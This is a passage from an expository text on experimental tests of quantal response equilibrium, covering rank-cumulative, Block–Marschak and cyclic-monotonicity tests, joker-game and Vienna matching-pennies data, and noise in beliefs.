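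Suppose subjects choose the better of two actions 70 percent of the time when it is worth $1 more than the other, but only 60 percent of the time in a second game where it is worth $2 more. A logit model fits each game separately, with a λ of 0.85 per dollar in the first and 0.20 in the second, but no single noise distribution fits both. A player takes the better action whenever the noise in favour of the worse one is smaller than the payoff advantage. If that noise is below $1 in 70 percent of draws, it is below $2 in at least 70 percent, so the rate of choosing the better action cannot fall when the advantage rises from $1 to $2.

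This argument doesn't require the noise to be independent, symmetric or exchangeable, but testing it takes enough data. With 100 choices in each game, a drop of ten percentage points is only about one and a half standard errors.

### Ranking actions by how much they gain

When players have more than two actions, the test compares groups of actions. Haile and colleagues calculate each action's expected payoff in both games from the payoff table and how often opponents played each action. They then rank the actions by how much their expected payoffs rose from the first game to the second. Under invariance, the probability of the top-ranked action cannot fall, nor can the total probability of the top two, the top three, and so on. Haile and colleagues call these totals *rank-cumulative probabilities*.

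Suppose that from the first game to the second, the payoff to action A rises by $2, the payoff to B rises by $1 and the payoff to C falls by $1. In the first game, subjects chose A, B and C 20, 30 and 50 percent of the time. To pass the test, they must choose A at least 20 percent of the time in the second game, and A or B at least 50 percent. Frequencies of 35, 20 and 45 percent pass, even though subjects chose B less often after its payoff rose. Frequencies of 30, 18 and 52 percent fail because A and B together account for only 48 percent.

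If a player chooses A or B in the first game under a given noise draw, that action still beats C in the second game under the same draw, because it has gained more than C. The player may switch between A and B, but never from either to C.

The test rejects separable noise with a fixed distribution in Selten and Chmura's first pair of games, at least if subjects care only about their average points. The two games differ only by constants, so Up's disadvantage relative to Down depends only on how often Column plays Left. Column played Left less often in the second game, which widened the disadvantage from 2.4 to 3.8 points. Under separable noise with a fixed distribution, Row should have played Up no more often than in the first game, but Row played it more often.

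Some economists doubt that a player's noise stays the same when the player's own stakes change. To address this doubt, Haile and colleagues suggest a version of the test in which the experimenter changes only Column's payoffs. Row's expected payoffs then change only because Column plays differently, so the test needs only the weaker assumption that Row's noise does not depend on Column's payoffs.

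### Removing actions

An experimenter can also leave the payoffs alone and take actions away. Suppose that a player chooses action 1 over action 2 in 90 percent of choices between those two, and action 1 over action 3 in 80 percent of choices between those two. Action 1 then loses to action 2 in 10 percent of noise draws and to action 3 in 20 percent, so it loses to at least one of them in at most 30 percent. When all three actions are available, the player must choose action 1 at least 70 percent of the time:

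P₁(1, 2, 3) ≥ P₁(1, 2) + P₁(1, 3) − 1.

The player must also choose it at most 80 percent of the time, because adding an option cannot make an existing option more likely to be chosen.

H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak derived inequalities of this kind in 1960 for individual choice. Choices from all three actions and from each pair give nine such inequalities. In 1978, Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that if a person's choices from every possible menu satisfy all the inequalities, some joint distribution of the noise explains those choices.

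This test assumes less than invariance does. The noise on the remaining actions must stay the same when another action is removed, but it may change when payoffs change. Noise that grows with the stakes therefore doesn't invalidate the test.

However, opponents react when a player's options change. If Row can no longer play scissors in rock-paper-scissors, paper becomes safer for Column, so Column plays it more often, which makes rock worse for Row. Row's expected payoffs have changed, so the inequalities no longer apply.

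Haile and colleagues identify two kinds of games that avoid this problem. In one, the opponents' payoffs do not depend on what anyone else does, so the opponents have no reason to react when the experimenter removes some of one player's actions. In the other, two players move in turn, and the experimenter removes some of the first mover's actions. The second mover sees which action the first mover took, and in the model responds to it the same way whatever else was available. Real second movers may not, since someone who receives a stingy offer might resent it less if the proposer had nothing better to offer.

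### Cyclic monotonicity

The third test, by Melo and colleagues, uses the social surplus function W, whose slopes are the choice probabilities. W is convex, so it never falls below its tangent at any list of payoffs U. For any other list U′, therefore,

W(U′) ≥ W(U) + Σⱼ Pⱼ(U)(U′ⱼ − Uⱼ).

Now take several games, go from each to the next, and return to the first. Adding up the inequalities for all the steps cancels every W, because each appears once on both sides. What remains is *cyclic monotonicity*:

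Σₘ Σⱼ Pⱼ(Uᵐ)(Uⱼᵐ⁺¹ − Uⱼᵐ) ≤ 0,

where Uᵐ is the list of expected payoffs in game m. The cancellation needs the same W in every game, and therefore the same noise distribution.

For a cycle of two games, the condition becomes Σⱼ (U′ⱼ − Uⱼ)(P′ⱼ − Pⱼ) ≥ 0. Payoffs and probabilities must on balance move in the same direction. If there are only two actions, with a payoff gap g and a probability p for the first, it reduces to

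(g′ − g)(p′ − p) ≥ 0,

so a larger advantage cannot lower the choice rate. In the opening example, the product is (2 − 1) × (0.60 − 0.70) = −0.10, a violation. With two actions, comparing every pair of games is enough.

With three actions, longer cycles can reveal violations that the two-game formula misses. Suppose that A is worth $1 in the first game, B in the second and C in the third, and the other two actions are worth nothing. In each game, subjects choose the $1 action 40 percent of the time, the next action in the order A, B, C, A 50 percent of the time, and the remaining action 10 percent of the time. From the first game to the second, A loses a dollar and 30 percentage points, while B gains a dollar and loses 10 points. The sum is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, which is not negative, so this pair of games passes, as do the other two pairs. But at each step around the three-game cycle, the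 dollar moves from an action chosen 40 percent of the time to one chosen 50 percent of the time, which contributes 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The total is 0.30, and separable noise requires it to be zero or less.

The rank test rejects these choices from two games alone, because B gained the most but became less popular. For any two games in which players have three or more actions, the rank test is stricter than cyclic monotonicity. The frequencies of 30, 18 and 52 percent, which failed the rank test above, satisfy cyclic monotonicity because 2 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.12 − 1 × 0.02 = 0.06. Melo and colleagues state that cyclic monotonicity implies the rank condition for two games, but it does not in this example.

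The difference arises because cyclic monotonicity requires only that W be convex. W is also convex for players who like to randomise, including the bidder who chose the medium bid more often when the high bid improved. Passing the test therefore does not favour separable noise over a preference for randomising, though failing it counts against both kinds of model.

### Four joker games

Melo and colleagues applied the test to four versions of O'Neill's card game, each played with a 1, a 2 and a joker. In one version, Row gets 30 units if both players play the joker or if they play different numbers, and 10 otherwise. Column gets 10 when Row gets 30, and 30 when Row gets 10. The other three versions change some of Row's payoffs but none of Column's. In the Nash equilibrium of all four, Row plays each card a third of the time.

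The subjects were 96 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, who met a randomly drawn opponent each round and experienced both roles. In two sessions they played two of the games for 20 rounds each, and in the third they played all four for 10 rounds each. These are the pooled frequencies, in percent:

| Game | Change in Row's payoff | Row: 1, 2, joker | Column: 1, 2, joker |
|---|---|---|---|
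| 1 | none | 27.3, 34.9, 37.8 | 32.5, 30.8, 36.7 |
| 2 | 55 instead of 30 if both play the joker | 25.3, 30.4, 44.2 | 35.9, 43.9, 20.2 |
| 3 | 25 instead of 10 if both play the same number | 34.0, 46.4, 19.6 | 25.8, 32.3, 41.9 |
| 4 | 20 instead of 10 if both play 1 | 47.3, 22.0, 30.7 | 48.7, 14.7, 36.6 |

Four games form 20 cycles, so the test has 20 inequalities for each role. The test statistic is the sum of squared violations, with each violation measured in standard errors before squaring. For the pooled data it was 68.2, well above the 5 percent critical value of 30.0. Row accounted for all of it, with a statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 26.3. Column's statistic was zero because the pooled frequencies satisfied all of Column's inequalities.

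The pooled frequencies also show where Row went wrong. All three pairs of games that include game 4 violate the condition, and the other three pairs satisfy it. In game 4, a better payoff for matching on card 1 drew Row players to that card. Column, who wins those matches, played card 1 nearly half the time, which made card 2 the best choice for Row:

| Row's card | Expected payoff, game 1 | Expected payoff, game 4 | Frequency, game 1 | Frequency, game 4 |
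|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27% | 47% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 35% | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 17.3 | 38% | 31% |

Card 2's popularity fell the most even though its payoff rose the most. With 100 units worth 90 cents, choosing card 1 instead of card 2 cost less than two cents, but the inequalities must hold even for mistakes this small.

Melo and colleagues also tested each subject separately, which lets the noise differ from person to person. They assumed that each subject expected opponents to play as the subject did in the other role. The test rejected QRE for 29 of the 96 subjects at the 5 percent level. The lack of rejection for the others is weak support for QRE, because each subject made only 40 choices, split between two roles. Those choices violated 42 percent of the inequalities on average, while someone who ignored the payoffs would violate roughly half.

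### Relaxing several assumptions at once

Melo and colleagues calculated expected payoffs in money, assuming that subjects were risk-neutral. In the Bank of Canada working paper *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) show how to test the model without knowing the noise distribution or how players value money.

Their game is a version of matching pennies. Row gets a prize if both players choose their first action, €16 if both choose their second, and €8 otherwise. If Row's prize stays the same and only Column's payoffs change, Row's expected advantage from the first action is a straight-line function of how often Column plays the first action. This is true however Row values the euro amounts. Two games in which Row chooses the first action equally often must give Row the same advantage, so the researcher can match games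 on Row's choice rate. Suppose that matching gives these invented numbers:

| Row plays first action | Column plays first action, Row's prize €10 | Column plays first action, Row's prize €40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 15% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

Column's rates rise in equal steps when Row's prize is €10, so if noise is invariant they must also rise in equal steps when it is €40, as they do here. If the rates at €40 had been 10, 15 and 30 percent, no combination of utility function and invariant noise could explain the results. The full test uses every prize instead of matched games. It estimates a flexible utility function and noise distribution, then checks whether subjects' choices depart systematically from those estimates in the middle range of prizes.

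In December 2022, 100 participants at the University of Vienna each played 200 rounds in a fixed role, with random rematching. The prizes for Row and Column varied independently between €10 and €48. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested whether each participant's choices were a quantal response to the opponents' actual choice frequencies. Assuming risk neutrality and logistic errors, they rejected this hypothesis for 70 percent of participants. Relaxing one of the two assumptions lowered the share to about 50 percent, and relaxing both lowered it to 30 percent.

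Even 30 percent may be too high, because the flexible test of the equilibrium can reject a true QRE too often. When Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated 200 choices from a QRE with lopsided noise, the test wrongly rejected it 16 percent of the time at the 5 percent level. With 2,000 choices, the flexible test's error rate fell to about 8 percent, while a test that assumed logistic errors rejected the true model every time and one that assumed risk neutrality rejected it 94 percent of the time.

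Pooling the participants in each role made rejection certain under every set of assumptions:

| Utility | Noise | Test statistic, pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Logistic | 245.7 |
| Flexible | Logistic | 181.5 |
| Risk-neutral | Flexible | 94.7 |
| Flexible | Flexible | 93.8 |

The 5 percent critical value is about 12.6. In the pooled data, the shape of the noise matters much more than risk attitudes, and the estimated utility function is nearly linear up to about €40. With 10,000 choices in each role, the test can detect very small departures. QRE with flexible noise still reached more than 90 percent on a scale from random play to the best achievable fit, and it predicted the choices of participants left out of the estimation better than logit did.

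The estimated noise has more small and very large errors than a logistic distribution, and fewer in between. It is also not centred on zero, as participants chose the action at the top of the screen as if it were worth about €3 more than it was. This bias is tied to a player's own action, so separable noise can represent it, but i.i.d. and exchangeable noise cannot. A researcher who assumes either of these would mistake the bias for a failure of the model.

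### Noise in beliefs

All of these tests calculate expected payoffs from what opponents did. If players' beliefs about their opponents are wrong, or vary from one decision to the next, the calculated payoffs aren't the ones they responded to. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, proposed *noisy belief equilibrium*, which puts all the noise in players' beliefs. Players best-respond to beliefs that scatter around the opponents' true frequencies, with half too high and half too low.

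Choice frequencies from a single matching pennies game cannot distinguish noisy belief equilibrium from regular QRE, because the two models allow exactly the same outcomes (Friedman and Ward, 2019, *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*). For one of the paper's games, each model allows 15 percent of all possible outcomes, and a model with noise in both beliefs and choices allows 51 percent.

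Their games have this form, where a payoff of 20 is a 20 percent chance of winning $10:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| Down | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

If player 1 believes that player 2 will play Left with probability b, Up is worth (X + 20)b − 20 more than Down. An error of ten percentage points in the belief changes this payoff difference by 10 points when X is 80 but by only 2.1 points when X is 1. Noise in beliefs acts like payoff noise whose size depends on the payoff table, so it violates invariance. Its main weakness as a complete theory is that it cannot explain why players choose dominated actions, since no belief can justify one.

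To observe beliefs directly, Friedman and Ward ran an experiment at Columbia University with six values of X from 1 to 80. In the main treatment, 110 subjects first played the games. In a second stage, they stated the probability that an opponent had chosen a given action, then chose their own action. The payment rule gave them an incentive to report these beliefs truthfully. Each of the six games came up five times in this stage. Subjects never learned any results, so feedback could not change their beliefs.

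Even so, the gap between a subject's highest and lowest stated belief about the same game averaged 24 percentage points for player 1 and 21 for player 2. In a 2025 version of the paper, Friedman and Ward argue that neither learning nor measurement error can explain this variation, and estimate that noise in beliefs is as important as noise in actions for explaining the data.

Beliefs were also biased, which structural QRE rules out, and the bias differed by role. Player 1's beliefs were slightly too close to 50 percent. Player 2 expected player 1 to choose Up overwhelmingly when X was large and Down when it was small, but player 1 actually chose Up 50 percent of the time when X was 80 and 31 percent when it was 1.

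Subjects responded to payoffs much as the model requires, given their stated beliefs. Friedman and Ward estimated how each subject's choices changed with that subject's beliefs within a game, separately for low, medium and high beliefs in each game and role. The relationship had the predicted direction in 35 of 36 cases. Payoffs are constant within a game, so this is the two-action test with stated beliefs in place of observed frequencies, and the separable noise assumption passes it.

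Payoff monotonicity did worse. When X is 80 and player 1 believes that Left has a probability of 25 percent, Up is worth 20 on average and Down 15. Yet player 1 subjects with beliefs slightly above 20 percent chose Down more often than Up. Up wins nothing in three cases out of four here, so choosing Down makes sense for someone whose utility rises less than proportionally with the amount won. With square-root utility, for example, Down is the better action. Player 2's payoffs are symmetric, so this curvature does not affect which action is better, and player 2's choices showed no clear violations.

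### Which assumption failed

The tests by Haile and colleagues and by Melo and colleagues assume that noise is separable, that its distribution is the same in every game, that the researcher knows players' utility and that players have correct beliefs. They also assume that the same mixture of people, playing the same equilibrium, produced the data in every game. A rejection shows that at least one of these assumptions is false. Economists can change one assumption at a time and see whether the violation disappears.

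In Selten and Chmura's first pair of games, square-root utility would mean that the bonuses make Up a less bad choice for Row in the second game, even after allowing for the change in Column's play. The predicted direction then agrees with the data for both players. Generosity could also explain the observed change in play. The rejection is therefore at least as much evidence against the assumption that players are selfish and risk-neutral as against separable noise.

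Risk aversion does not explain why the joker games reject QRE. Melo and colleagues repeated the pooled test for a wide range of risk attitudes and rejected QRE every time. Wrong beliefs could explain the rejections. If Row players expected, as level-1 players would, that Column would play each card a third of the time, the pooled frequencies satisfy all 20 of Row's inequalities. But this explanation is post hoc, and it fits poorly with Friedman and Ward's finding that player 1, whose payoffs varied, reasoned more deeply about the opponent than player 2 did. Melo and colleagues also asked some subjects for their beliefs, without paying for accuracy. The individual test rejected QRE for similar shares of subjects whether it used those beliefs or opponents' actual choices.

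If the same people play every game and each has invariant separable noise, differences in their noise can't cause violations of cyclic monotonicity. Their average choice probabilities are the slopes of the average of their surplus functions, which is also convex, so the pooled data must satisfy the condition. Golman's objection to a single λ for everyone therefore doesn't apply to this test. Differences in utility or beliefs can still cause violations, as can a change in who plays. This last cause matters for the joker games, because the three sessions played different sets of games.

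Invariance is easiest to protect through the design of the experiment. If the experimenter changes only Column's payoffs in matching pennies, Row's own stakes stay the same. Row's first action then becomes better for Row whenever Column plays its first action more often, whether or not Row is risk averse. If Row responds by choosing that action less often, neither risk aversion nor noise that grows with Row's own stakes can be the reason. In the Vienna data, Row chose its first action more often as Column's prize rose, the direction QRE predicts.

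Separability is the hardest assumption to isolate. With two actions, control costs and a taste for variety restrict choices in the same way as invariant separable noise, so neither the Vienna experiment nor Friedman and Ward's can distinguish them from it. That requires at least three actions and either the rank test or the Block–Marschak inequalities, which rule out complementarity between actions.
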